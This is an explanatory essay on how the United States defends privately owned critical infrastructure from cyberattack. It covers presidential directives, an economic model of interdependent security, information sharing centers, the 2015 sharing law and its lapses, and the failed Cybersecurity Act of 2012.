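# Critical infrastructure protection and the public–private model of cyber defense

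## Why governments rely on private owners to defend critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety, such as the power grid, telephone and internet networks, water supply, banks, hospitals and railways. In the United States, private companies own much of it, and cities and other public bodies own a good deal of the rest. Since the late 1990s, the federal government has defended these systems from cyberattack mainly through public–private partnership, in which firms choose to cooperate and the government offers them information, help and legal protection. In 2026 it extended this approach to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Attackers target these companies as they do power utilities, but the companies' own products can also harm other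 people. Whether an arrangement designed for victims of attack can govern such companies is an open question. The answer depends largely on why the partnership took the form it did and which problems voluntary cooperation can solve.

### What counts as critical, and who takes part

No single U.S. government list of critical systems has lasted. President Clinton's 1996 executive order covered infrastructures so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on defense or the economy. The Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* lists the order's eight categories, which range from telecommunications and electric power to emergency services and continuity of government. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63, instead defined critical infrastructure as the physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy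 and government."

Officials sort these systems into sectors. There were 17 in 2003 and 18 from 2008, when critical manufacturing was added, and there have been 16 since a reorganization in 2013. A firm's sector determines which federal agency it deals with but does not by itself oblige the firm to do anything. Officials also tried to list critical assets one by one, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, early federal surveys lacked rigor and gave inconsistent results. Policy has since moved toward keeping whole interdependent systems working, even if a particular substation or switch fails.

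The owners and operators run the systems and pay for most of their defense. In each sector they can form a sector coordinating council, a self-governed body that any company in the sector may join for free. *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a matching council of government officials. A lead agency heads the government council. Many of the lead agency assignments date from PDD-63, which gave banking to the Treasury, electric power to the Department of Energy, and water to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates across all the sectors.

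Sector regulators, by contrast, have legal power over one industry and can issue orders and penalties. In electricity, the Department of Energy leads the partnership and a separate commission regulates the industry. In some sectors, however, the same officials do both jobs. "Partnership" is then an awkward term, because a company may hesitate to describe its weaknesses to someone who can fine it.

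The councils also need a legal exemption to meet in private, because a 1972 law opens the meetings of federal advisory bodies to the public. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council provided that exemption. The Trump administration abruptly ended the council in March 2025, which frustrated and alarmed infrastructure operators, Smart Cities Dive reported. Such a sudden loss is possible because the system is voluntary and no firm or agency has a duty to keep it going. CISA announced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, more than a year later, on June 30, 2026. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) describes its four types of council. CISA appoints the members, and CyberScoop reported that key meetings will again be exempt from transparency laws.

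### From the 1997 commission to the 2024 memorandum

The 1996 order created the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, led by the retired general Robert Marsh, to work out how to protect these systems. Its members came from federal agencies and from companies including AT&T, IBM and Pacific Gas and Electric. After fifteen months the commission published its findings in *Critical Foundations* (1997). It had found no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple the country, but it worried that the means to do harm had become as cheap as a personal computer and a telephone line to an internet provider. It was also concerned that growing links between the power and communications networks meant a routine fault could cascade into a regional outage.

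The commissioners argued for partnership because only the owners had enough knowledge of their systems, and the access, to defend them, while only the federal government had the intelligence services, police powers and armed forces to find and deter a hostile state. Each side therefore needed to tell the other what it knew, and the commission called information sharing the most immediate need. The commissioners also adopted several principles, including that voluntary cooperation would be more effective and efficient than legislation or regulation, and that owners already had a strong economic stake in protecting their assets.

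The point about knowledge has held up well. The Cipher Brief's *Who's In Control?* later defended it, arguing that private companies can change cyberspace because they build and maintain it, while government brings money, staying power and tools such as indictments and sanctions. It concludes that industry should lead most partnerships, with government following, though government should still regulate when markets fail. The point about economic stake is weaker, and the commission's own text gives reasons to doubt it. The commissioners warned that an attacker will enter through the most weakly defended of several connected networks, and that owners might need to set security standards for those they connect with. If they are right, an owner's safety depends partly on how well others defend their networks.

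PDD-63, which Clinton signed in May 1998, turned most of this into policy. A senior official in each lead agency was to find a counterpart from industry, and the two were to draw up a plan for their sector. The FBI was to run a national warning center, and the government would encourage industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to collect and pass on warnings about threats. Clinton set a five-year deadline for being able to protect the country's critical infrastructure from serious deliberate attack. The directive relied on mild measures for so large a goal. Market incentives were the "first choice," and agencies could turn to regulation only after "a material failure of the market" to protect health, safety or well-being. Even then, they had to consider alternatives first, such as economic incentives or better information. The directive included no test for when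 a market had failed, which has left room for argument ever since.

Three later presidents rewrote the directive but kept its approach. George W. Bush's 2003 version expanded the list to 17 sectors and gave agencies the lead role that PDD-63 had given to individual officials. A national plan in 2006 confirmed voluntary partnership as the main method. Barack Obama's 2013 directive set the present 16 sectors. Joe Biden replaced that directive in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22, which kept the 16 sectors, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in its guide *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025). Under the memorandum, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the whole effort through CISA's director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024).

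WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing center, told its members that the 2024 memorandum gave more weight to minimum security requirements, in line with a national cyber strategy that acknowledged the limits of a voluntary approach. The memorandum is the most recent directive in the series, but its standing is uncertain. A White House order of March 2025 listed it among policies for review and possible modification. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) then said that the "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for every kind of disaster alike, had reached the limit of its usefulness, and called for targeted investments with measurable returns.

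### Do private firms own 85 percent of it?

Much of the public case for partnership starts from the claim that private companies own 85 percent of American critical infrastructure, so government cannot protect it alone. Lawfare's *Is It Really 85 Percent?* reports that the FBI's director, a leading senator on cyber policy and the *New York Times* all repeated the figure after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company.

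Nobody seems to know where the 85 percent figure for private ownership of critical infrastructure came from. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, traced it to the government's 2002 homeland security strategy, which gives no source for it. Even The Cipher Brief, which relies on the figure, concedes that it "varies depending on who is doing the guessing."

Three students at George Washington University, advised by Rosenzweig, tried to measure private ownership in the water, nonnuclear energy, and food and agriculture sectors. Peterson explains in *And What It Means For Government Action / Inaction* that they looked at both the share of companies that were private and the share of the population those private companies served. The two shares can differ widely. In Florida, private owners have 77 percent of the utilities, but the 23 percent that are publicly owned serve 92 percent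 of the people.

The number of owners is useful for estimating how many managers must be persuaded, and the population served for estimating how many people a failure would hurt. A larger public share would not give the federal government control, because many public owners are local bodies, such as city water departments, which, like private utilities, do not take daily orders from federal agencies. A bigger problem with the argument, which even a perfect ownership figure would not solve, is that governments regularly impose binding rules on private property. The 1997 commission itself credited regulation in several infrastructures with a record of success. Private ownership is a good reason for government to need the owners' cooperation, but whether that cooperation should be optional depends on whether owners, left to themselves, would protect their systems enough.

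### How one firm's weakness becomes another's loss

Owners have a reason to avoid breaches, but they do not bear all of the harm. An intrusion at a utility can cut off a hospital's power, and an intrusion at a software supplier can cause a bank to lose data. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and that the firm therefore tends to ignore. When many systems depend on one firm or share its software, the firm's weakness is a systemic vulnerability because the harm spreads well beyond the firm.

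In *Interdependent Security*, the economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analyzed how this affects the incentive to invest. They began with airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless carrier. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 traveled that way, from Malta through Frankfurt to London. Kunreuther and Heal then applied the same reasoning to computer networks, where one unprotected machine can let an intruder into all the others.

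The simplest version has two identical firms. Each can pay c for protection, which removes its own breach risk, p. Whether or not a firm is protected, an unprotected neighbor infects it with probability q. A breach costs L, and a firm can suffer that loss only once.

If the neighbor has protected itself, a firm without protection expects to lose pL, so it buys protection if c is below pL. If the neighbor has not, protection costs c and the firm still expects to lose qL to infection through the neighbor. Without protection, it expects to lose pL + (1−p)qL, where the factor 1−p reflects that infection adds no loss if the firm has already suffered a breach of its own. The firm therefore buys protection only if c is below pL(1−q). This threshold is lower because the firm would sometimes pay for protection and suffer the loss anyway.

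If L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, the thresholds are 20 when the neighbor protects itself and 14 when it does not. Kunreuther and Heal take q to be no larger than p for computers on a network, but the higher q here would fit a supplier that attackers break into to reach its customers. The table shows one firm's expected total cost at two prices of protection.

| The firm's choice | Neighbor protects itself | Neighbor does not |
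|---|---|---|
| Protect, at c = 16 | 16 | 46 |
| Protect, at c = 22 | 22 | 52 |
| Do not protect | 20 | 44 |

At a price of 16, a firm with a protected neighbor does best to protect itself, because going unprotected would cost it 20. A firm with an unprotected neighbor does best to do nothing, which costs it 44, because protecting itself would bring its total cost to 46. So "all protect" and "none protect" are both stable, since neither firm gains by changing course alone. Each firm's cost is 16 if both protect and 44 if neither does, yet two sensible firms can remain unprotected indefinitely. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

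The problem is worse when protection costs 22, because going without is then cheaper whatever the neighbor does. The expected cost is 20 rather than 22 if the neighbor protects itself, and 44 rather than 52 if it doesn't. Neither firm therefore protects itself, and each expects to lose 44, although each would pay only 22 if both protected themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them than cooperating.

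On a computer network, every unprotected firm is another way in, so the highest price at which a firm will protect itself regardless of what the others do falls quickly as unprotected neighbors are added. With the same p, q and L, that price is 14 for one unprotected neighbor, about 4.8 for four and about 0.8 for nine, and it approaches zero as the network grows. The fall is less steep for airlines, because a bomb can explode only once, whereas a computer virus can damage every machine it reaches.

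Kunreuther and Heal's model is simpler than a real sector. Its firms are identical and know the odds exactly, protection removes all of a firm's own risk, and p and q stay fixed whatever the firms do. Real attackers seek out unprotected firms, and real firms differ in size and cost. When costs differ enough, the model has a stable outcome in which one firm protects itself and the other does not, which seems closer to a sector with a few rich banks and many small ones. The 1997 premise still fails, because a firm can have a strong stake in its own assets and still protect them less than the group needs.

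### What information, standards and compulsion can change

Government and industry have three broad tools for moving firms out of the bad outcome, and they act on different parts of the model.

Information affects firms' decisions by changing what they believe. At the earlier price of 16, a firm that wrongly puts its own breach risk at 0.1 expects to lose 10 and sensibly declines to buy protection. If a warning raises its estimate to the true 0.2, protection becomes worth buying, provided the neighbor is protected too, so news about what the neighbors are doing matters as much as news about the attackers. At a price of 22, accurate information does not help by itself, because the firm already knows that it would be spending 22 to avoid a loss of 20. It helps only if it makes defense cheaper, for instance by showing which few flaws attackers really use. Once the price falls below 20, the firms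 again face a coordination problem, and below 14 each protects itself whatever the other does.

A standard, meaning an agreed set of practices, changes what firms expect of each other. When protection costs 16, that can be enough without enforcement, because if each firm has good reason to think the other will follow the standard, following it is also cheapest. In a large group, persuading a critical mass of firms may be enough, because the rest then gain by joining. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could coordinate this. For example, the international airline association might have required its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. When protection costs 22, a purely voluntary standard breaks down because a firm saves a net 2 by quietly dropping it. Doing so also adds 30 to its neighbor's expected losses. Only a penalty, such as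 refusing to do business with firms that drop the standard, would hold the group together.

Compulsion changes the payoffs. A fine makes protection the better choice, even beside an unprotected neighbor, if it exceeds the gap between c and the lower threshold, which means more than 2 at a price of 16 and more than 8 at a price of 22. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but somebody has to pay it, whereas the government never has to collect a fine that works. Legal liability would go further, because a firm that had to cover the damage it passed on would protect itself at any price below (p+q)L, here 50. Kunreuther and Heal like liability in theory but doubt it would work in practice, because tracing a loss to its origin is slow and expensive. In the Lockerbie case, forensic experts took months to establish which bag had held the bomb. A rule requiring protection, enforced by inspections,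 avoids that problem. At a price of 22, it would leave both firms better off, since each would pay 22 instead of an expected 44.

PDD-63 ranked these tools, with information and incentives first and regulation last. That order suits a sector where protection costs 16 but fails in one where it costs 22. Officials see unprotected firms in both sectors, and telling the two apart requires knowledge of costs and risks that the firms have and the government mostly lacks. The best argument for letting owners decide is that a regulator without this knowledge can guess wrong and do damage. If protection actually costs 50, a rule requiring it makes each firm 6 worse off than leaving everyone exposed.

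This result holds only if L covers all the harm. In the model, L is the firm's own loss and excludes the harm to people who lose power or water. Kunreuther and Heal make the same point about buildings, whose collapse hurts more people than the owner, and they consider this a separate justification for building codes. Suppose each breach costs the public another 100 on top of the firm's 100. The expected harm per firm is then 88, so protection at 50 is well worth having. Even perfectly coordinated firms would not buy it, because each would spend 50 to reduce its own expected loss by 44.

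## Information sharing centers and the law that shields them

PDD-63 called for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Most are nonprofits that firms in a single sector run and fund through dues. Financial firms opened the Financial Services ISAC in 1999. Other sectors followed, but few had the banks' money or their long experience of pursuing thieves who targeted more than one bank.

### From one bank's alarm to a sector's warning

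Suppose a bank employee opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. The file installs a malicious program that starts sending data to an unfamiliar server, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alarm. The security team disconnects the machine and picks out details that would help others recognize the same attack, such as the server's address, the email's subject line and a digital fingerprint of the file. Security specialists call these details indicators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives the government's definition, a "technical artifact or observable" suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or may already have succeeded. An indicator describes the attacker and doesn't have to reveal much about the bank's customers or losses, so it is easier to share.

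The team removes any personal details and submits the indicators to the center through a secure portal, with or without the bank's name. It also attaches a color from the Traffic Light Protocol, a labeling scheme common among security teams. Red restricts the information to the people in the exchange, amber lets recipients use it inside their own organizations, green allows sharing with the wider security community, and clear permits publication.

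The center's analysts compare the submission with others. A suspicious server reported by one bank may be a false alarm, but the same server reported by three banks probably means a campaign. The analysts then send members a warning that describes the attack without naming the victims. The other banks block the server's address and search their records for earlier contact with it. Any bank that finds a match can report it, which helps the analysts see how far the attack has spread. If members' security software reads indicators in a standard format, it can block the address within minutes without human involvement.

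A Treasury office also takes government intelligence about threats to financial firms, rewrites it in unclassified form and passes it to the sector, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

WaterISAC works along similar lines, but many water utilities struggle with the first and last steps. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and a small one may have no one whose main job is security. It may never notice an intrusion, and so have nothing to submit. If it receives a warning and needs to search its network records, it may not have kept any. The dues are also harder to justify to a town council than to a bank's board. Information can make defense cheaper, as in the earlier model, but only for a firm with staff who can act on it.

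### Why firms keep quiet, and what the 2015 law offers them

A bank that finds an intruder in its network has several reasons not to tell anyone. Customers may sue, and their lawyers could demand anything the bank sent to its ISAC. A regulator might treat the report as an admission of poor security. Regularly sharing operational details with competitors can attract antitrust suspicion. A leak could frighten customers away. The bank also gains little directly from warning others, and it can free ride by reading their reports without contributing any.

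Congress tried in the early 2010s to address the legal fears. Its bills ran into public distrust of government surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for 'long-term' reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). Opinion shifted in 2015, when a breach at the government's personnel office exposed data on more than 21 million current and former federal employees. That December, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, set to expire after ten years.

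Sharing under the law is voluntary. The law authorizes companies to monitor their networks and exchange threat information with each other and the government, and it protects them if they follow its rules. For example, they must remove personal information not directly related to the threat before sharing. The Congressional Research Service lists protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that sharing does not forfeit attorney-client privilege and that the law overrides conflicting state rules. The law also limits how regulators can use the information. The table shows these protections alongside the fears about sharing.

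| Fear | What the 2015 law provides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Immunity for monitoring and sharing that follow the law's rules | Customers can still sue over the breach itself |
| Regulators | A ban on using shared indicators to punish lawful conduct | Regulators can investigate by other means, and can draw on the indicators when writing cybersecurity rules |
| Antitrust | An exemption for exchanging threat information | Price-fixing stays illegal |
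| Reputation | Exemption from public records laws | Leaks, and separate duties to disclose some breaches |
| Free riding | Nothing | Firms can receive warnings without sending any |

The law does not address free riding, which is a serious gap. Suppose ten banks belong to a center. Preparing a report costs a bank 3 units, counting staff time and legal risk, and saves each of the other nine banks 1 unit. The other banks gain 9 units in total, but the bank that wrote the report loses 3. Even if a liability shield cuts the cost to 1 unit, the bank still loses by reporting.

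Reciprocity can solve this. If every bank files one report a year, each spends 3 and saves 9, so they all gain even without a shield. But this works only if a bank that stops contributing risks losing the others' reports. Security chiefs who know each other can enforce that informally, by no longer calling a bank that never calls them. They can't do this in a large anonymous feed, where anonymity eases firms' fears for their reputations but also hides which of them are free riding.

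### What the government's own feed delivered

The best-documented attempt at large-scale sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA has run since 2016 to carry out the 2015 law. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. Indicators then pass from machine to machine in near real time. Participants include federal agencies, companies, state and local governments, foreign partners and ISACs, which can relay what they receive to their own members.

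In September 2024, the Homeland Security inspector general published a damaging audit of the service. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 percent. A follow-up a year later, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), adds figures for later years, which also count defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

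| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two contributors account for most of the fall and recovery in the right-hand column. One federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data out of its own system. Its departure accounts for nearly the whole drop from 2021. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined, which supplied 89 percent of that year's public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Those percentages imply that the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million without it, not much more than the year before. The column is therefore a poor guide to how willing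 firms in general are to share. The participant count is a better one. The number of companies and other non-federal members fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

CISA's management is partly to blame. The agency stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and the auditors tried unsuccessfully to interview its senior leaders about the decision. One major organization learned of the service only through its own research. CISA also planned an online marketplace to attract contributors, but it reorganized its offices and never launched the marketplace. The agency could not say what the service had cost, though by 2025 officials put the running cost at about $1 million a month. That is around $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants, but the cost per user is lower if ISACs pass the data on.

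The data also had quality problems that better marketing would not have fixed, and DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on them. An earlier joint review by several inspectors general, which Mondaq summarizes, found that the biggest barriers were in the automated service itself. It sent everyone the same all-inclusive feed, which is of little use to organizations as different as a bank and a water utility. In 2023–24, the Treasury did not use the service to receive indicators, although it is the lead agency for the sector best equipped to use them.

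Private participants who responded to the auditors called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The joint report of December 2025 concluded that sharing had improved over the previous two years and found no known instance of the harm to privacy that was feared in 2015.

These audits count participants and indicators and check procedures, but none tests whether sharing reduces breaches. Testing this would be difficult because firms that join tend to be better funded and better at spotting intruders. Members could therefore report more breaches than outsiders even if they were safer.

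Supporters instead point to particular cases. Wiley Connect credits the 2015 law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign against telephone networks, and quotes an FBI official who said that containing the hackers depended on telecom companies inviting the bureau's technical teams in. This is good evidence that cooperation helps after hackers have broken in, but having investigators on site is very different from receiving a feed of indicators.

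### How the supports weakened in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 law expired on September 30, 2025, and its protections lapsed until November 12. They lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A short extension ended each lapse. The February extension was retroactive and ran to the end of September. The Senate then put another extension into a stopgap funding bill. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, reported at the start of September that the House had approved the bill and sent it to the president. It became law, which prevented a third lapse that autumn. The protections will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress acts again.

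Few people in Washington oppose the information sharing itself. The White House wants a long-term renewal of the law, and in November 35 business groups asked for a ten-year one. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul says a long-term renewal must come with a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His demand stems from anger over past work on online content by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the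 information-sharing law, which is also abbreviated CISA.

When protection lapses, firms can still share information, and what they shared earlier stays protected, but anything they share during the lapse does not get that protection. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might then become less willing to share and that the market for outside security services could collapse. So far the effect looks much smaller. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting.

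The lapses are weak evidence of the law's effect, since they were short and firms could reasonably hope for retroactive protection. Still, Daniel's account fits the incentives of reciprocal sharing. Companies that already trust each other have reasons to continue without legal protection, while a newcomer sees only the legal risk. If that is right, an unreliable law does the most damage in the sectors where sharing is weakest.

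The law's definitions are also out of date. They do not explicitly cover the industrial control systems that run pipelines and dams, or devices such as home routers, both of which state hackers now target. They do not mention AI either, although AI developers have also begun to share security information. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, to give Congress time to update the definitions.

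The government's meetings with industry suffered a longer interruption. After the Trump administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025, some sectors stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government, industry representatives told a sister publication of Smart Cities Dive. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official writes that the old exemption let officials call meetings quickly, choose members for their expertise, and skip some public record-keeping, though people could still request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The writer concedes that the old sector councils had faults, including stagnant membership and recommendations of uneven quality. They also kept sectors apart, even though a flaw in one cloud provider can harm hospitals and pipelines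 at once.

ANCHOR-CI, the replacement, can set up councils that cut across sectors, which addresses that last fault. CISA controls membership and can remove any council member, which may bring in new people but makes candor riskier for a company that disagrees with the agency. ANCHOR-CI runs for two years at a time and lacks the liability protections that industry representatives say they had under the old council. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's ISAC, argues that companies had relied on those protections to talk frankly about their weaknesses. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still setting up the structure in September 2026, after losing about a third of its staff.

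The Multi-State ISAC, the information sharing center for state and local governments, had long relied on federal money to offer free membership. CISA ended its funding agreement with the center on September 30, 2025, the same day the 2015 law expired, and the center began charging dues. Its members include the kind of small public bodies that run many water systems. These members have the least money for dues and the fewest staff to replace the center's services.

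### What trust and money can and cannot do

Some of the largest infrastructure companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, responded in February 2026 by launching the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it grew out of an earlier working group of energy, finance and telecom executives, who had found that each sector planned well for its own problems but poorly for failures in other sectors. The alliance plans to map the suppliers and technologies that several sectors depend on, from GPS satellites to undersea cables. It also wants a plan for who makes which decisions if, for example, a hurricane and a major cyberattack hit the same region. Its other two aims are to help the government counter hostile hackers and to advise on legislation.

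The alliance meets the conditions under which voluntary sharing works best. Its members can afford full-time security teams, depend on each other's services and expect to keep dealing with each other for years. It is also selective about membership, so members can see who contributes. Its leaders still say they need government help. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, points out that a private group lacks the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity that federal partnerships once offered.

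But the alliance wants operators with resources to contribute, and will consult small utilities without necessarily admitting them. Badly protected neighbors outside the alliance can still infect its members, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model. The alliance can identify those neighbors and may choose to help them, but it can't make them spend money on security.

Sceptics of sharing can also point out that even a perfect warning system leaves most of a firm's incentives unchanged, as in the earlier example with protection at 22. A warning can help a firm block one known server, but attackers can rent another, and the firm's outdated equipment stays in place. The 2015 law does not require a company to fix a weakness it has heard about, so a company that shares diligently can still leave its own network open.

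ISACs are also badly placed to solve the coordination problem, because that requires a firm to know how well its neighbors are defended. ISAC warnings mostly describe attackers, and they omit the victim's name so that members will be willing to report attacks. A bank can learn within minutes which server to block without ever learning whether a neighboring power company has secured its own network.

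The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that Congress could require infrastructure companies to share threat data, or require it of cybersecurity firms and cloud providers that already collect such data from many customers. The second option looks more practical, because a single platform supplied most of the government's feed in 2024. Requiring a few such companies to share would reduce free riding where the data is most concentrated, and would spare small utilities a task many of them cannot perform. The utilities would still need money and staff to act on what they received.

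## The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and the voluntary framework that replaced it

The information-sharing law that Congress passed in 2015 leaves companies free to ignore the weaknesses they hear of. Three years earlier, the Senate considered a bill that would have ended this freedom for the country's most critical systems. Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the Senate's homeland security committee. They introduced the bill in February 2012 with two Democratic committee chairs, Jay Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein. Within a year the bill had failed, and President Obama had ordered a federal laboratory to write a voluntary framework instead.

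### From duties to incentives

The U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (S. 2105) would have given the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to identify the sectors at greatest risk, after which it would have designated the most critical systems in each. The department could have designated a system only if damage to it, or an intruder's access to it, could reasonably lead to an extraordinary number of deaths, prolonged mass evacuations, catastrophic economic damage or a severe loss of national security capability. Designation applied to particular systems rather than whole companies, so a power company's control center might have been covered but not its billing office. Owners could have challenged a designation in federal court.

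Owners of designated systems would have had to meet performance requirements, which set a result and leave the method to the owner. A requirement might be that an intruder in a utility's office network cannot reach the pumps, which the utility could meet with a firewall or two entirely separate networks. Industry groups would propose the requirements, and the department would write its own only if none of theirs were good enough. Every year, owners would certify that they met the requirements or submit an outside assessment. They would also have to report significant incidents. Owners that broke the rules and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time would face civil penalties. Owners that complied would not have to pay punitive damages, the extra sum a court awards to punish a wrongdoer.

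The bill largely exempted technology companies. The department could not have designated a commercial software or hardware product as critical infrastructure, or regulated its design. A utility would have been responsible for running flawed software safely, but the company that wrote the software would not have been responsible for the flaws.

By summer the sponsors knew they could not get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. On July 19 they introduced a revised *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), S. 3414, which made the security standards voluntary. A council of federal agencies would adopt practices proposed by each sector's coordinating council, adding to them where they were inadequate. An owner could then apply for certification, either by swearing under penalty of perjury that it followed the practices or by submitting an outside assessment. An owner that later stopped meeting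 the requirements and did not correct the problem would lose its certification.

Certified owners would get protection from punitive damages, faster security clearances, priority for technical help and better threat information. Like the subsidy in the earlier two-firm model, these rewards would work only if they were large enough to make protection worth its cost, and they probably were not. Courts seldom award punitive damages, and such lawsuits were already hard to win because it is difficult to trace a loss to one company.

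Two parts of S. 3414 were less voluntary than its sponsors suggested. Owners of the most critical systems would have had to report significant incidents. A regulator that already had power over an industry's security could have made the bill's cybersecurity practices mandatory, and would have had to explain to Congress if it had not done so within a year.

### Checklists, slow rules and cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, led the opposition. It sent Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, to testify against the original bill. In *Securing America's Future*, Ridge (2012) argued that a "light-touch" program would become rigid once officials began running it, and that companies would then shift their attention from security to compliance. If every company met the same requirements in much the same way, he argued, an attacker who learned to get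 past one company's defenses could get past the others'. He also warned that outside audits would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and might expose confidential details. He objected that a broad incident reporting duty would overwhelm the government with data, and that the bill did not oblige the government to share its own information.

Senator John McCain and seven other Republicans offered a rival bill, the SECURE IT Act. Its main provisions would have removed legal barriers to information sharing, increased penalties for computer crime and updated the security rules for federal agencies' own networks. Contractors who provided an agency with cybersecurity services would have had to report significant incidents to it, but the bill created no new power to regulate. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senators Renew Push to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, Senator Ron Johnson, one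 of the sponsors, argues that regulation cannot keep up with technology.

The best evidence for that view came from Senator Charles Grassley's speech in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). Grassley said the Department of Homeland Security had spent five years and nearly $500 million on a security program for chemical plants, and had only just begun to approve security plans for the more than 4,000 sites involved. S. 2105 would have put the same department in charge of designating systems and setting requirements across the economy.

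General Keith Alexander, who ran both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, answered the charge that rules go out of date. Writing to McCain for Cyber Command, he explained that the requirements would specify results and let companies choose their methods, so the law wouldn't lock in any particular technology. This answers Johnson well but Ridge less well, because even a rule about results tends to turn into a checklist when someone has to enforce it. Inspectors can't observe whether a network will withstand next year's attack, so they tend to check things they can observe, such as whether passwords are long enough and whether somebody signed the incident plan. Ridge's point about uniform defenses is less persuasive, because owners were free to choose different measures and many already ran the same software.

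Alexander also told McCain that recent events had shown that a purely voluntary, market-driven system was not enough. At the end of July, in a National Security Agency letter to Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid, he called for better information sharing and for minimum security requirements that were developed with industry and not too burdensome. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted minimum standards, according to Next TV's *Joint Chiefs Chair Says Cybersecurity Legislation a Must*. Supporters of S. 3414 cited both letters, though by then the bill no longer required owners to meet a minimum standard.

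The sponsors relied heavily on warnings of a "cyber 9/11." Introducing the original bill, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2012), Lieberman also disputed owners' claims that their systems were safe because they were not connected to the internet. Experts had told the committee that truly isolated systems hardly existed, and the Stuxnet worm had shown that a single thumb drive could infect one anyway. In the autumn Lieberman cited two new attacks. One had wiped 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and the other had repeatedly knocked the websites of large American banks offline over several weeks. These attacks proved that the danger was real, but the bank attacks are poor evidence that minimum standards would have helped, because the banks were among the best-defended and most closely regulated companies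 in the country.

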